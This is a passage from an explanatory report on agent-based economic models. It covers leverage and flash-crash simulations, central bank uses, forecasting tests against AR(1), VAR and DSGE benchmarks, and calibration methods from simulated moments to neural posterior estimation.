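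Earlier models had explained these "fat tails" by adding traders who follow trends, which many economists consider irrational. The funds in this model buy when prices are low, which normally steadies a market. They are forced to sell only when they reach their leverage limit, and all the largest price falls happened while at least one fund was at its limit. The random orders before a crash were usually no larger than normal. Competition also encouraged borrowing. When nine funds had a leverage limit of 3 and the tenth had a higher one, the tenth earned better returns and attracted more money.

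Thurner and colleagues then tested a common safeguard, in which banks lower the leverage limit when prices become volatile. In their formula, a limit of 10 drops to 5 if the standard deviation of the price reaches 10% of true value. The safeguard makes sense for one bank and one fund, but when every bank used it, all the funds had to sell at the same time, and defaults rose if the normal limit was between 7 and 15. Kohli's AI advisers with volatility targets cause problems in much the same way.

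The outcome depends on a behaviour rule that Thurner and colleagues call "fairly arbitrary". If funds never sold in a falling market, and a failed fund handed its shares to the bank, which kept them, the feedback would disappear, and so would the danger to the whole market. Something like this happened when hedge funds run by Bear Stearns failed and the lender, unable to find buyers, held the assets.

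A more detailed market model also suggests that the effect of leverage depends on how other traders set their prices. Novotny (2026), in *Herding and Liquidity in Order-Book Markets. III*, simulated leveraged investors in a market where other traders post standing offers to buy and sell. When those traders based their offers entirely on the asset's true value, even a leverage of 8 caused no margin calls. When they gave true value a weight of 5% and the latest price 95%, γ fell from 6.5 without leverage to 2.3 with a leverage of 12. The noise traders in Thurner and colleagues' market close only about 1% of the gap to true value in each period, which may be why leverage had such a strong effect there.

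In Novotny's market, leverage caused crises only when some traders followed the recent price trend. Thurner and colleagues' finding that crashes can happen without trend followers may therefore not hold in more realistic markets.

Novotny found that the danger depends mainly on how far the price can fall before the first forced sale. If a lender requires an investor's own money to be at least a share *m* of the assets, this buffer is

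(1/λ − *m*) / (1 − *m*)

A leverage of 8 with *m* = 10% and a leverage of 10 with *m* = 7.5% both give a buffer of just under 3%. In both cases, one side of the market had no offers about 39% of the time. A lender who demands a larger safety margin can therefore destabilise the market as much as one who allows more borrowing. Novotny tested this with only one combination of trend-following and attention to true value, so the result may not hold more generally.

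### Flash crashes and trading speed

On 7 October 2016 the pound fell by nearly 10% against the dollar within about 40 seconds and recovered most of the loss within ten minutes, according to *The 2016 Sterling Flash Episode* (2018), a post on Bank Underground, the Bank of England's staff blog.

Researchers at the Office of Financial Research, a US government body that studies financial risks, had already modelled crises in which some traders need to sell immediately while potential buyers take longer to decide. *Agent-based Model for Crisis Liquidity Dynamics* (Bookstaber and Paddrik, 2015) cites the crash of 1987 and the failure of the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management as examples.

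*The deeds of speed*, by Kårvik, Noss and colleagues at the Bank of England (2018), describes a model with only five traders. Each time step is one second of a 7.5-hour trading day.

- A noise trader places random orders.
- A fundamental trader buys when the price is below its estimate of true value and sells when it is above.
- A momentum trader buys after the price has risen and sells after it has fallen.
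- Two market makers post standing offers to buy and sell, and profit from the difference between the two prices. After sharp price moves they offer less and widen that difference, in case other traders know something they do not.

Each trader's speed is represented by a fixed probability of being able to act in any given second. Kårvik and colleagues chose five settings, including some of these speeds, so that simulated prices resembled real pound-dollar prices. They compared eight statistics, such as volatility and the frequency of large moves, and all eight fell within the target range in 53% of simulations. Prices stayed orderly in this version, which had no high-speed traders.

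The researchers then made the momentum trader and one market maker much faster. In a typical flash crash, a large random sale used up many of the offers to buy. The fast market maker treated the sale as a sign of bad news, lowered its price and withdrew offers. The momentum trader responded to the falling price by selling into a market with few buyers, which pushed the price down further. The fall ended only when the slower fundamental trader could buy.

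Flash crashes became more frequent as the two fast traders became faster. The crashes required fast selling, fast withdrawal of offers and slow bargain hunters at the same time. Speeding up only one of the fast traders was not enough to cause a crash, and neither was a large sale on its own.

Kårvik and colleagues also tested a circuit breaker, a rule that halted trading for five minutes if the price moved by more than 1.5 standard deviations within a minute. Flash crashes became smaller and rarer, but the design of the test made this likely. The halt itself limits how far the price can fall. The researchers also gave all traders the same speed for five minutes after trading resumed, to imitate the auctions that some exchanges hold after a halt, and this temporarily removed the main cause of crashes in the model.

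The simulated traders also cannot anticipate a halt. Real traders might rush to sell before one, and Kårvik and colleagues acknowledge that such changes in behaviour could make their results unreliable. Still, Borsos, Carro and colleagues (2025) report in *Agent-based modeling at central banks* that another model from the Office of Financial Research supports trading pauses for the similar reason that they reduce differences in how quickly traders make decisions.

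The data support the calm version of the Bank's model better than the crash version. The target ranges came from prices on 3 October 2016, four days before the pound's flash crash. The researchers chose the higher speeds themselves. The simulated crashes unfold roughly as real ones do, but nobody fitted the model to a real crash.

### What central banks used

Borsos and colleagues surveyed ABM research from 24 central banks and seven other institutions, including the International Monetary Fund. The earliest studies simulated payment systems. Financial stability became the dominant subject after the 2008 crisis. Research on inflation and climate change began in 2016, and on digital currencies in 2021.

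This list overstates official use because Borsos and colleagues included any study with at least one author at such an institution and counted most network models and system-wide stress tests as ABMs. They also work at central banks, and several of them build these models. Central banks have publicly reported using fewer models than this in policy work.

| Central bank | Model | Examples of use |
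|---|---|---|
| ECB | Networks of banks, funds and insurers | Finding institutions whose failure would spread; a climate stress test |
| Bank of England | Housing market | Risks from landlords who buy homes to let |
| Hungary | Housing market | Effects of mortgage limits, financial support and building costs |
| Hungary | Network of banks | Regular stress tests since 2016 |
| Canada | Whole economy | Covid-19 lockdowns and supply problems |
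| Spain | Network of banks | Losses after a severe shock to the banking system |

The stress-testing models follow losses from one institution to the next. When a bank fails, its creditors lose the money they lent it. If a bank has to sell assets quickly, their price falls, and every other bank or fund that holds them loses money too. Regulators who check each bank separately miss these losses. Plassard notes that Britain's financial regulator made this mistake before the crisis.

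The Bank of England's housing model, published in 2016, contains 10,000 households that rent, own their homes or buy homes to let. A single bank offers them mortgages within limits that a central bank sets. In one experiment, no more than 15% of new mortgages could go to households borrowing at least 3.5 times their income. House prices then rose and fell less sharply.

Another Bank model simulated runs on funds that hold corporate bonds. Investors withdraw money after poor returns, the funds sell bonds to pay them, and the sales lower bond prices, which leads to more withdrawals. Spreading the withdrawals over 20 trading days instead of one reduced the price swings, especially after large shocks.

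Plassard, whose history goes up to about 2020, found that the Bank used ABMs to inform only its macroprudential policy, the rules meant to protect the financial system as a whole. It did not use them to set interest rates or to coordinate interest rates with financial regulation. The models were poorly suited to those tasks. The bond and currency market models contained no banks. The housing model had one bank, which could not fail because the researchers gave bankrupt households enough money to keep paying. None of the three models could simulate losses spreading through the banking system.

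The Bank's researchers have since connected the housing model to a model of the wider economy, but the policy uses Borsos and colleagues list for the Bank still concern financial stability. The Bank of Canada has gone further by becoming the first central bank to give ABMs a formal place in its modelling strategy, as "specialty models" for possibilities too complex for its main model.

Borsos and colleagues also see ABMs as a complement to standard models. ABMs can represent many kinds of households and firms, show which groups a policy would affect most, and produce booms and busts without an outside shock. But they require a lot of data and computing power, their behaviour rules are hard to specify, and it can be hard to tell what caused a result. The survey shows that central banks have found uses for ABMs, but not whether ABMs improved their decisions.

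### The economists' objections

Some economists at the Bank of England were cautious about agent-based models. Misa Tanaka, the head of the Bank's research hub, told Plassard that the behaviour rules are often arbitrary, that many models have dozens of parameters, and that it can be very hard to tell which part of a model drives its results. The housing model has more than fifty parameters, and with that many to adjust, a modeller can reproduce a boom or a crash for the wrong reasons. Tanaka also considered agent-based models worse at forecasting than standard models, although some newer ones compete with them.

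Francesca Monti, who helped develop the Bank's forecasting models, doubted that the rules in an ABM would stay the same after a change in policy. Lucas made the same objection to the models of the 1970s. Rational expectations offer some protection against it, because agents' forecasts have to be consistent with what happens in the model, so a modeller cannot assume that everyone keeps making the same mistake. In Thurner and colleagues' model, by contrast, the funds go through crash after crash without learning to keep cash in reserve, although a fund with cash could buy cheaply after the next one. Monti did not claim that DSGE models escape Lucas's objection entirely.

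The modellers accept part of the criticism. Farmer and Foley warned in 2009 that researchers often choose behaviour rules by "common sense and guesswork", and that cause and effect are difficult to trace in a complicated simulation. They recommended testing each part of a model against reality and adding complexity only when necessary.

They also argue that economists worry too much about individual psychology. In *Economics needs to treat the economy as a complex system*, Farmer (2012) considers realistic institutions and interactions even more important than realistic behaviour. Margin calls are a good example, because the loan contract forces a fund to sell regardless of what the fund expects to happen next. Thurner and colleagues therefore maintain that the feedback would occur even if all investors were fully rational.

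This answer is only partial, because the contract determines when a fund has to sell, but not how much it chose to borrow or who will buy from it. Rational investors might borrow less if they expected a crash, or hold cash to buy at low prices. Novotny's results suggest that the buyers' behaviour can determine whether there is a crisis.

The assumption that traders follow fixed rules is easier to defend when the traders are computer programs. Kårvik and colleagues considered ABMs promising for this subject partly because trading algorithms follow predetermined rules. The argument is weaker for agents built on language models, which can read about a new regulation and change their behaviour.

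Modellers can also let agents change their strategies. Choi and Choi describe a common method, in which the share of traders using strategy *h* in the next period is

exp(βΠ*ₕ*) / Σ*ⱼ* exp(βΠ*ⱼ*)

Here Π*ₕ* is the strategy's recent profit, the sum covers all strategies, and β sets how strongly traders respond to profits. If two strategies earned 1 and 0, the better one attracts 73% of traders when β = 1 and 99% when β = 5. Traders can therefore abandon a strategy that stops working. But they react only to past profits, so they would not prepare for a policy a regulator had announced in advance. The modeller also has to choose a value for β, in addition to the model's other parameters.

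### Why some models were more credible

The Bank of England's models benefited from addressing narrow questions. Plassard found that all three models the Bank's staff built from 2016 onwards followed the same pattern. Regulators were already worried about a particular market, and the researchers modelled how a shock could grow there and then tested a remedy. A narrow model is also easier to question. When the researchers stopped landlords in the housing model from buying as prices rose and selling as they fell, the housing cycles almost disappeared, so anyone who doubts the result knows to check that behaviour.

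Detailed data reduce the need for guesswork. The Hungarian housing model represents four million households and the country's entire housing stock. Hungary's central bank also based its network model on records of loans between banks, loans to firms, and firms' links with their suppliers. François Lafond of INET Oxford, a research institute that develops ABMs, says that better data, computers and calibration methods have removed many technical barriers. Data on behaviour are harder to find but exist for some markets. In one survey for the Bank of England, about 60% of landlords said they would sell if prices fell by more than 10%.

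Comparing a model's results with those of other methods can reveal mistakes that would be missed if the model were used alone. The Bank of England used its housing model together with other evidence on landlords, and the Bank of Canada uses its ABM alongside its main model. In a Bank of Spain study, De Grauwe and Gerba found that a model whose agents have limited rationality matched the evidence on the effects of interest-rate changes more closely than a DSGE model did.

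Agreement between ABMs is less informative when the models share an origin. Housing models for Britain, Denmark, Italy and Spain all suggest that limits on mortgage lending dampen house-price cycles. However, the Danish, Italian and Spanish models were adapted from the Bank of England's, so an error in the original could affect all of them.

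## Have such models forecast real economies?

Agent-based models of whole countries now forecast economic output about as well as some standard models, and a related model predicted the fall in British output during the first Covid-19 lockdown to within a percentage point. These forecasts depended on detailed official statistics and on behaviour that changes slowly, and economies of AI agents so far offer little of either.

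### What counts as a forecast

Modellers can often adjust a model until it reproduces the past. *Data-Driven Economic Agent-Based Models* (2024) traces such efforts back to Bergmann, whose 1974 model of the United States fitted official statistics from 1967 to 1970. An out-of-sample forecast is a harder test, because the modeller did not use data from the forecast period to build or adjust the model. For example, the modeller might use data up to the end of 2012, run the model forward and compare the result with the actual data for 2013. Repeating this from many starting dates helps to rule out luck.

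The usual score is the root mean squared error, where *n* is the number of forecasts:

√[ (1/*n*) · Σ (forecast − actual)² ]

Because of the squaring, one miss of 4 percentage points counts as much as sixteen misses of 1 point.

The score means little until it is compared with that of another forecast. The simplest common benchmark is a first-order autoregression, or AR(1), which predicts a variable from its own last value. Suppose an economy normally grows by 0.4% a quarter and half of any deviation carries over to the next quarter. If growth is −0.6% this quarter, the AR(1) forecast is −0.1% for the next quarter and 0.15% for the one after. A vector autoregression (VAR) uses the past values of several variables, so weak exports can lower the forecast for output. Because a VAR has many more coefficients to estimate, it often forecasts worse than an AR(1).

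The third standard comparison is with the DSGE models described in the previous section. Outperforming them is a modest achievement. *Macroeconomic Forecasting from Input-Output Tables Alone* (2026) cites research in which DSGE models were no more accurate than simple statistical benchmarks when forecasting more than one quarter ahead.

### Austria, with one agent per person

*Economic forecasting with an agent-based model* (Poledna, Miess and colleagues, 2023) presented the first ABM that could compete with these benchmarks. The model has one agent for each of Austria's 8.8 million inhabitants and more than half a million businesses in 62 industries. Input-output tables, the official record of what each industry buys from the others, determine how much of each input a firm needs. Most other parameters also come straight from official accounts. In the version for late 2010, for example, households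 plan to spend 94% of their expected disposable income on consumption, because that share reproduces the national total.

Each forecast starts from a copy of the economy in one particular quarter, with the right output, industry sizes and number of firms. In every simulated quarter after that:

1. Firms and households predict output and inflation with their own AR(1) rules, which they re-estimate as new data arrive.
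2. Firms use these predictions to set prices and production targets, then borrow, hire and produce.
3. Customers choose firms at random, with better odds for large or cheap ones. Firms store what they cannot sell and tend to produce less in the next quarter.

The forecast is the average of 500 runs. The researchers repeated the procedure from 39 starting quarters between 2010 and 2019, looking up to three years ahead. Put on a common scale, their results for GDP give these typical errors, in percent of GDP:

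| Model | 1 quarter ahead | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAR | 0.45 | 1.78 | 4.06 | 5.83 |
| AR(1) | 0.52 | 1.26 | 2.12 | 2.89 |
| DSGE | 0.51 | 1.36 | 2.16 | 2.78 |
| ABM | 0.51 | 1.33 | 2.19 | 2.97 |
| VECM | 0.40 | 0.77 | 1.34 | 2.06 |

The ABM's error at three years is 49% lower than the VAR's, but the AR(1) does just as well as the ABM with a single equation. The VECM, a VAR with the added assumption that variables such as output and exports return to a stable long-run relationship, has the lowest errors at every horizon. Poledna and colleagues did not test whether its lead over the ABM could be due to chance.

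Even the 49% gain over the VAR was not statistically significant. The test period of just under ten years contains only about three separate three-year stretches, so the 39 starting dates provide much less evidence than 39 independent tests would.

The ABM and the AR(1) match closely, probably because firms in the model plan their production with AR(1) forecasts. In calm years, when firms have enough labour, capital and credit to carry out their plans, the economy tends to grow at about the rate they expected.

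The ABM gives more detailed forecasts, but their accuracy is uneven. One quarter ahead, its error for construction was 24% lower than a VAR's. Three years ahead, its error for real estate was almost four times the VAR's, partly because official figures for that industry depend on how statisticians estimate rents. The ABM forecast household consumption worse than the AR(1) over the first year and better after that, though these differences could be due to chance.

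Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because the researchers used revised statistics and Austria's input-output tables appear four to five years late. The researchers accept this limitation and say they mainly wanted to know how well the model fits the Austrian economy.

### Canada and the rest of the OECD

The Bank of Canada's main ABM builds on the Austrian one. Hommes, He and colleagues (2025), in *CANVAS*, call its forecasts competitive with those of a VAR and a DSGE model. Poledna and Kaniovski (2026), in *Economic Forecasting with an Agent-based model*, report its errors for the same years as the Austrian test. The ABM's GDP error was about the same as the VAR's one quarter ahead, 17% lower at one year and 33% lower at three, and the last two differences were statistically significant. At one year, the ABM's GDP error was less than half that of ToTEM III, the DSGE model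 the Bank uses for its projections.

The ABM forecast other variables less well. Its error for consumption was 52% higher than the VAR's after one quarter and 68% higher after two, and it had no clear advantage on inflation beyond the first quarter. The comparison also leaves out the AR(1). In Austria, an AR(1) beat the VAR on GDP by 29% at one year and 50% at three, so the Canadian gains may be due more to a weak benchmark than to the ABM.

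The best evidence against that suspicion comes from *Forecasting Macroeconomic Dynamics using a Calibrated Data-Driven Agent-based Model*, by Wiese, Kaszowska-Mojsa and colleagues (2024). They added a housing market, more varied households, and firms that plan further ahead to the Austrian design, and applied it to all 38 OECD countries, with one agent for every thousand real ones. They also adjusted the parameters that official accounts do not supply until the model's output resembled past data. In 33 countries, the new model's three-year forecasts of all five measures (GDP, inflation, investment, household consumption and government consumption) had lower errors than those of both an AR(1) and the Austrian design.

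The 38 OECD countries provide a much larger test than Austria alone, but their economies boom and slump together, so they amount to fewer than 38 independent trials. Wiese and colleagues also did not compare the model with a vector error correction model (VECM), which had done best in Austria.

### The lockdown of 2020

Forecasts are much more accurate when the modeller knows what shocks are coming. Poledna and colleagues showed this by giving their models the true future paths of exports, imports and government consumption. The autoregression's error in forecasting GDP three years ahead halved, from 2.89% to 1.44%, and the agent-based model's fell from 2.97% to about 1.26%. Forecasters don't normally have such information, but in spring 2020 they had something like it, because governments announced which businesses had to close.

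In May 2020, Anton Pichler and colleagues at Oxford forecast that British output in the second quarter would be 21.5% lower than at the end of 2019. The Office for National Statistics later estimated the fall at 22.1%. In an illustrative scenario that the Bank of England also published in May, output fell by close to 30%.

The Oxford model is simpler than the Austrian one, with a single firm representing each industry. The researchers first estimated each industry's direct losses, based on whether it counted as essential, whether its staff could work from home and how far demand for its products would drop. The model then used input-output tables to calculate how these losses would spread to other industries. An industry that loses its suppliers can run on its stocks for a while but must then cut production, which deprives its customers of inputs.

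How far the damage spreads depends on which inputs an industry cannot do without. A steelworks stops when it runs out of iron ore but can run for months without management consultants. Standard input-output models treat both as indispensable, an assumption that would have made the simulated collapse much worse. Pichler and colleagues instead asked industry analysts to rate how important each input was. They later found that the results depended strongly on this choice and on the size of firms' inventories.

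Oxford Martin School's *Agent Based Modelling Comes of Age* (2025) presents the prediction of Covid-19's effect on the British economy as a recent high point for ABMs. The prediction's great strength is that the researchers published it before the official figure existed, which is not true of the tests on Austria and Canada. But it is a single forecast of one quarter, and much of its accuracy came from good estimates of the direct losses. The lockdown also left people and firms little freedom to respond, so the model needed few assumptions about how they make decisions.

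Poledna and colleagues also used their model of Austria to forecast the pandemic's effects over a longer period, and concluded that recovery could take several years. Austria's main forecasting institutes expected much the same. This agreement makes the ABM more credible but doesn't show a clear advantage over the institutes' forecasts.

### Can they predict a crisis nobody announced?

The financial crisis of 2008 is a better comparison for collective failures, since it grew largely inside the economy. Hommes and Poledna (2026), in *Forecasting economic crises*, report that an ABM of the euro area predicts the start of the recession without any outside shock, and that its out-of-sample forecasts beat the benchmarks. Part of the mechanism is that falling asset prices reduce firms' collateral, so firms can borrow and invest less, which weakens the economy further.

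If this holds up, it would be the most important result in the field. But the researchers built the model long after the crisis. They could keep later data out of its parameters, but they already knew that credit had been central when they chose what to include in the model. In a 2023 version of the study, Hommes and Poledna called their work on the same three crises (2008, the European debt crisis and Covid-19) "scenario analysis", which seems a fairer name for it.

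Evaluating a model's warnings also requires counting the false ones. Suppose a crisis begins in one quarter out of 100, and a model gives a warning before 90% of crises but also in 5% of all other quarters. Only about 15% of its warnings would be right. Poledna and Kaniovski compare the model's forecasts for the crisis with those for one normal year, but estimating the rate of false alarms would require many normal years.

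### What carries over to economies of AI agents

Wiese and colleagues say the new models can forecast because they start with the firms, debts and incomes of a real country. Older ABMs gave agents random starting conditions and were meant only to resemble a plausible economy. A comparable model of AI agents would need data on how much money each agent controls, which AI model it runs on and what risk limits it has. National accounts record what industries buy from each other, but not whether a person or an AI agent placed the order.

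The national models also rely on stable habits. Poledna and colleagues had 13 years of quarterly data before their first forecast, and could reasonably assume that Austrians would go on saving and spending much as before. If a company replaces its AI model after a year, researchers have only four quarterly observations of that model. Financial markets produce data faster, on about 250 trading days a year, and researchers can test a new AI model before anyone deploys it. Such tests could make up for some of the missing data on the agents' behavior, but they don't show how human investors will react to the agents.

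The tests above score the average of many runs, which can hide the crashes that worry regulators. If 1% of runs end in a 20% crash and the rest are normal, the crashes lower the average by only 0.2 percentage points. Checking a model's predicted crash risk against real events also takes a long time. If the true chance of a crash is 1% per quarter, there is a 67% chance of seeing none in ten years, so a decade without a crash could hardly distinguish a model that predicts this risk from one that predicts no risk.

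Less extreme predictions are easier to check. Kohli's main measure for AI wealth advisers is the five-day fall that only 1% of five-day periods exceed. A larger fall should happen about once every two years, so a few years of trading would provide a rough test, provided the advisers did not change much.

The lockdown forecast suggests a more promising use, which is helping a regulator estimate what would happen if the largest AI provider went offline for a day. The shock is known, and those directly affected can be listed. As in 2020, the modeller would need to know who depends on whom and how long each firm can manage without the missing input, but could guess much less about how agents think. AI providers already have short outages, so modellers could publish forecasts of the effects of the next one and check them within days.

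## How are the parameters of such a model set?

A modeller can set a parameter by measuring it (direct calibration) or by searching for a value that makes the simulation's output match real data (indirect calibration). Direct calibration requires data on the input itself, such as a survey of landlords or a record of loans between banks. Indirect calibration requires only data on results, such as past prices, so modellers use it for things they cannot observe, such as how strongly traders respond to a trend.

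Most large models use some parameter values measured directly from data and others found by different means. Platt (2019), in *A Comparison of Economic Agent-Based Model Calibration Methods*, notes that in some simple models almost every value can come straight from data. Platt counts about 100 parameters in the Bank of England's housing model. Its builders measured many of them and had to find the rest in other ways.

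Unlike a direct measurement, an indirect estimate depends on the rest of the model, because the search finds the value that works best given all the other rules. If one of those rules is wrong, the search may return a wrong value that compensates for the error.

### Calibrating the stop-loss market

In the stop-loss market from the first section, ten agents sell at losses of 1%, 2% and so on up to 10%, and each sale lowers the price by *k*%. Suppose an experimenter has measured the ten limits by testing the agents but doesn't know *k*. The experimenter has records only of how many agents sold after each shock, because other news was moving the price at the same time.

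After a 1% shock, one agent sells. The second holds, so 1 + *k* is less than 2, and *k* is below 1. After a 1.5% shock, two agents sell, so 1.5 + *k* is at least 2, and *k* is at least 0.5. The third agent holds, so 1.5 + 2*k* is less than 3, and *k* is below 0.75.

For any *k* below 1, all ten agents sell if the shock reaches a collapse point of 10 − 9*k* percent. The table shows what each observation would imply about the collapse point. The last row is a hypothetical larger shock.

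| Shock | Agents that sell | Possible values of *k* | Shock that would make all ten sell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | below 1 | between 1% and 10% |
| 1.5% | 2 | 0.5 to 0.75 | between 3.25% and 5.5% |
| 3% | 6 | 0.6 to 0.67 | between 4% and 4.6% |

The two small shocks leave the collapse point uncertain by more than two percentage points. The large one narrows the uncertainty to about half a point, but only because six of the ten agents sold, which is close to the collapse the modeller wants to predict. The range would be wider if the limits were uncertain too. For example, limits at 0.9%, 1.8%, 2.7% and so on with *k* = 0.4 would produce the same sales after the two small shocks.

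*Estimating Global Identifiability Using Conditional Mutual Information in a Bayesian Framework* (Bhola and Duraisamy, 2023) calls a parameter practically unidentifiable if the data contain too little information to estimate it with confidence. The paper proposes calculating, before running an experiment, how much the experiment would reveal about each parameter. For the stop-loss market, this calculation would show that many more days of small shocks add little information.

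Better records would solve only part of the problem. Even if the modeller could see exactly how far each sale moved the price and measure *k* directly, the measurement would come from calm days. In Kohli's price equation, a given sale moves the price three times as far when volatility is three times as high. A *k* of 0.4 on a calm day would therefore rise to 1.2 in a crisis that tripled volatility, enough for a 1% shock to make all ten agents sell.

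### Why the likelihood is out of reach

Statisticians normally estimate parameters with the likelihood, which is the probability that a model with given parameter values would produce the observed data. The version of the stop-loss market with random limits is simple enough for the likelihood to be calculated. After a 1% shock, a complete sell-off is six times as likely if *k* = 1 as if *k* = 0.9, so observing one is evidence for the higher value. The chance that nobody sells doesn't depend on *k*, so a day without sales provides no evidence about *k*.

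That calculation was possible because the model makes only ten random draws. A realistic model may make new draws for thousands of agents in every time step, and a huge number of histories can lead to the same prices. The likelihood is the total probability of all those histories. Dyer, Cannon and colleagues (2022) explain in *Black-box Bayesian inference for economic agent-based models* that the program defines this probability implicitly, but that nobody can calculate it in a reasonable time for most models. Modellers can still run the program, so they compare simulated data with real data instead.

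### The method of simulated moments

The best-known way to make this comparison is with moments, which are summary numbers such as the variance of returns or the correlation between one day's volatility and the next day's.

1. Choose a set of moments and calculate them from the real data. Call this list *g*.
2. Pick a set of parameter values θ, run the model several times with different seeds, and average the same moments over the runs. Call this list *ĝ*(θ).
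3. Calculate the distance between the two lists.
4. Try other values of θ and keep the one with the smallest distance.

The distance is

*f*(θ) = (*g* − *ĝ*(θ))′ *W* (*g* − *ĝ*(θ))

where the prime turns the column of differences into a row, and *W* is a table of weights. In the simplest case, *f* is the sum of the squared differences, each multiplied by its own weight. Modellers usually give more weight to moments that the data determine precisely.

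Suppose real returns have a volatility of 1.0%, with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points, and a kurtosis of 6, with a standard error of 2. Kurtosis measures how common extreme returns are. One candidate gives a volatility of 1.2% and the right kurtosis, so its distance is (0.2/0.1)² = 4. Another gives the right volatility and a kurtosis of 9, so its distance is (3/2)² = 2.25. The second candidate has the smaller distance, so the method selects it, although its extreme returns are much too frequent. This may be the wrong choice if the modeller cares mainly about crashes.

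Platt's main criticism is that the choice of moments is arbitrary and may miss something important. The method also returns a single best value without showing how many others would fit almost as well.

### Approximate Bayesian computation

Bayesian methods return a range of plausible values with a probability for each. The modeller starts with a prior, a distribution that expresses what is known about the parameters before seeing the data. Combining the prior with the data gives the posterior, the distribution of values that remain plausible. The exact formula requires the likelihood, but approximate Bayesian computation avoids it by trial and error:

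1. Draw a set of parameter values at random from the prior.
2. Run the model with them.
3. Measure the distance between the simulated and real data, usually from a few summary statistics.
4. Keep the values if the distance is no more than a tolerance ε, and discard them otherwise.
5. Repeat until there are enough kept values. Their spread approximates the posterior.

In the stop-loss market, a modeller might draw 1,000 values of *k* evenly between 0 and 1, simulate a 1.5% shock with each, and keep those that produce exactly two sales. About 250 would remain, spread evenly between 0.5 and 0.75. With about a third of these values, a 4% shock would make all ten agents sell. A modeller who used only the middle value, 0.625, would conclude that only a shock of at least 4.375% could do this, and would miss the risk. But that one-third figure depends on the prior, because every value in the range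 fits the data equally well.

If the modeller loosened the tolerance to accept one or three sales as well, about 833 of the 1,000 draws would be kept, including values of *k* near zero. A strict tolerance is more accurate but discards most of the runs, especially when there are many parameters. Dyer and colleagues note that the Bayesian methods economists had tried typically needed hundreds of thousands of simulations. The summary statistics can also lose information, just as moments can.

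### How well do the methods work?

Platt compared several methods on data from models whose parameter values were known. Two of the methods, like simulated moments, minimize a distance between the simulated and real series, but they define distance differently. One compares how often short patterns occur in each. The other builds a prediction rule from the simulated series and checks how well it predicts the real one. The Bayesian method treats simulated observations as independent draws from one distribution and uses a smoothed version of that distribution as an approximate likelihood.

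The table shows the distance between the estimated and true parameters, so lower is better. Platt ran each of the three search methods with two search algorithms, and the table gives the better result. The Brock–Hommes model is a small market in which traders switch between forecasting rules according to recent profits.

| Test | Parameters | Moments | Patterns | Prediction | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
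| Simple autoregression | 1 | 0.041 | 0.062 | 0.039 | **0.033** |
| Series with changing volatility | 2 | 0.070 | 1.005 | 0.104 | **0.046** |
| Same, other parameters | 5 | 0.652 | 0.756 | 0.747 | **0.168** |
| Random walk: date of a sudden change | 1 | 41 | 346 | 125 | **32** |
| Random walk: volatility before and after | 2 | 1.204 | **0.097** | 0.367 | 0.111 |
| Brock–Hommes market | 2 | 0.159 | 0.557 | 0.804 | **0.152** |
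| Brock–Hommes market | 4 | 0.245 | **0.211** | 0.852 | 0.290 |

The Bayesian method came closest in five of the seven tests and was never far off. One of the two exceptions, the test on the random walk's volatilities, was probably luck. The pattern method's error there was 0.097 with one search algorithm and 0.787 with the other, because a wide range of values fitted almost equally well.

Simulated moments failed on the same test. The true volatilities were 0.1 before the change and 0.2 after it, but both search algorithms put both values at 1, the highest allowed. The moments cover the whole series, so they mix the calm and turbulent parts. Models of crashes are hard to calibrate for the same reason.

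Platt then tried the Bayesian method on the Bank of England's housing model. It recovered four parameters well. With 19 unknown parameters, its estimates were off by no more than 15% of the search range for 11 of them, and by more than 35% for five. If the true values were spread evenly, guessing the middle of every range would put about six of the 19 within 15%. Platt used only one output series, and more data might have helped. But the test data came from the model itself, so the model's structure was exactly right, which is never true of a real housing market.

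### Neural posterior estimation

Newer methods extract more information from each run by training a neural network to infer the parameters from the simulated data.

1. Draw many sets of parameter values from the prior and run the model once with each.
2. Train a network that takes a simulated series as input and returns a probability distribution over the parameters. The training raises the probability that the network gives to the values that really produced each series.
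3. Give the network the real data. Its output is the estimated posterior.
4. If necessary, draw new values from this posterior, run the model with them and train again, so that more of the runs cover plausible values. The training has to correct for the fact that these values no longer come from the prior.

In step 2, training minimises the average of −log *q*(θ | *x*), where *q* is the probability density that the network assigns to the true values θ given the series *x*. The network can also learn summary statistics, so the modeller doesn't have to choose any.

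Dyer and colleagues tested this on models simple enough to have a known likelihood, so they could compare each estimated posterior with the correct one. In two versions of the Brock–Hommes market, the network's error was 31% and 49% lower than that of the Bayesian method Platt had favoured, and the network used 10,000 runs instead of 150,000. On a standard random model of three asset prices, its error was 73% lower with 1,000 runs instead of a million. But when they supplied their own summary statistics instead of letting the network learn them, the advantage disappeared in one of the Brock–Hommes versions.

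*Simulation-Efficient Double-Flow Neural Posterior Estimation for Agent-Based Models* (Zhang, Li and Tang, 2026) reduced the number of runs further by training a second network to generate artificial summaries of simulations. The method combined 9,000 of these summaries with 1,000 real runs. In one version of the Brock–Hommes market, calibration took 10 minutes instead of 65 and was more accurate. In the other version, the average error over ten attempts fell, but the median error did not.

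When the correct posterior is unknown, modellers can test the procedure on artificial data. They draw parameter values from the prior, simulate data with them, estimate the posterior and note where the true values fall within it. Over thousands of repetitions, the true values should fall in each tenth of the posterior a tenth of the time. Dyer and colleagues did this 5,000 times for another small market model and found only minor deviations. *Adapting Neural Posterior Estimators for Simulation-Based Inference in Agent-Based Models* (2026) cautions that passing this check does not establish that the posterior is accurate overall. The check also cannot show that the model resembles a real market, because all the data come from the model. Choi and Choi complain that researchers have long confused calibration with validation, which requires different evidence.

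### Replacing costly runs

A surrogate model is a statistical model that approximates a simulation. It takes little computation because it predicts the output directly from the parameter values, without simulating any agents. Furtado and Andreão (2022), in *Machine Learning Simulates Agent-Based Model Towards Policy*, trained one on 11,076 runs of a model of Brazilian cities. They estimate that these runs would take nearly 300 hours on a 20-core server. Their surrogate was a random forest, a large set of decision trees whose predictions are combined. It predicted the results of a million more parameter combinations, which would have taken about three years to simulate at the same speed.

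Surrogates can also speed up the search for the best parameter values. Habtemariam and Lee (2026), in *Machine learning-assisted calibration of Agent-based Models*, describe the following procedure:

1. Simulate 50 random sets of parameter values and measure how well each fits the data.
2. Train a surrogate to predict the fit from the parameter values.
3. Let a search algorithm propose 50 new sets, for example by combining and slightly altering the best ones so far.
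4. Rank the new sets with the surrogate and simulate only the best 25.
5. Retrain the surrogate with these results and return to step 3.

Over 50 rounds, this requires simulating 1,275 parameter sets instead of 2,500. Habtemariam and Lee ran the model 20 times per set, so the surrogate saved about 24,500 runs. In the Brock–Hommes market, it cut average computing time by 37%.

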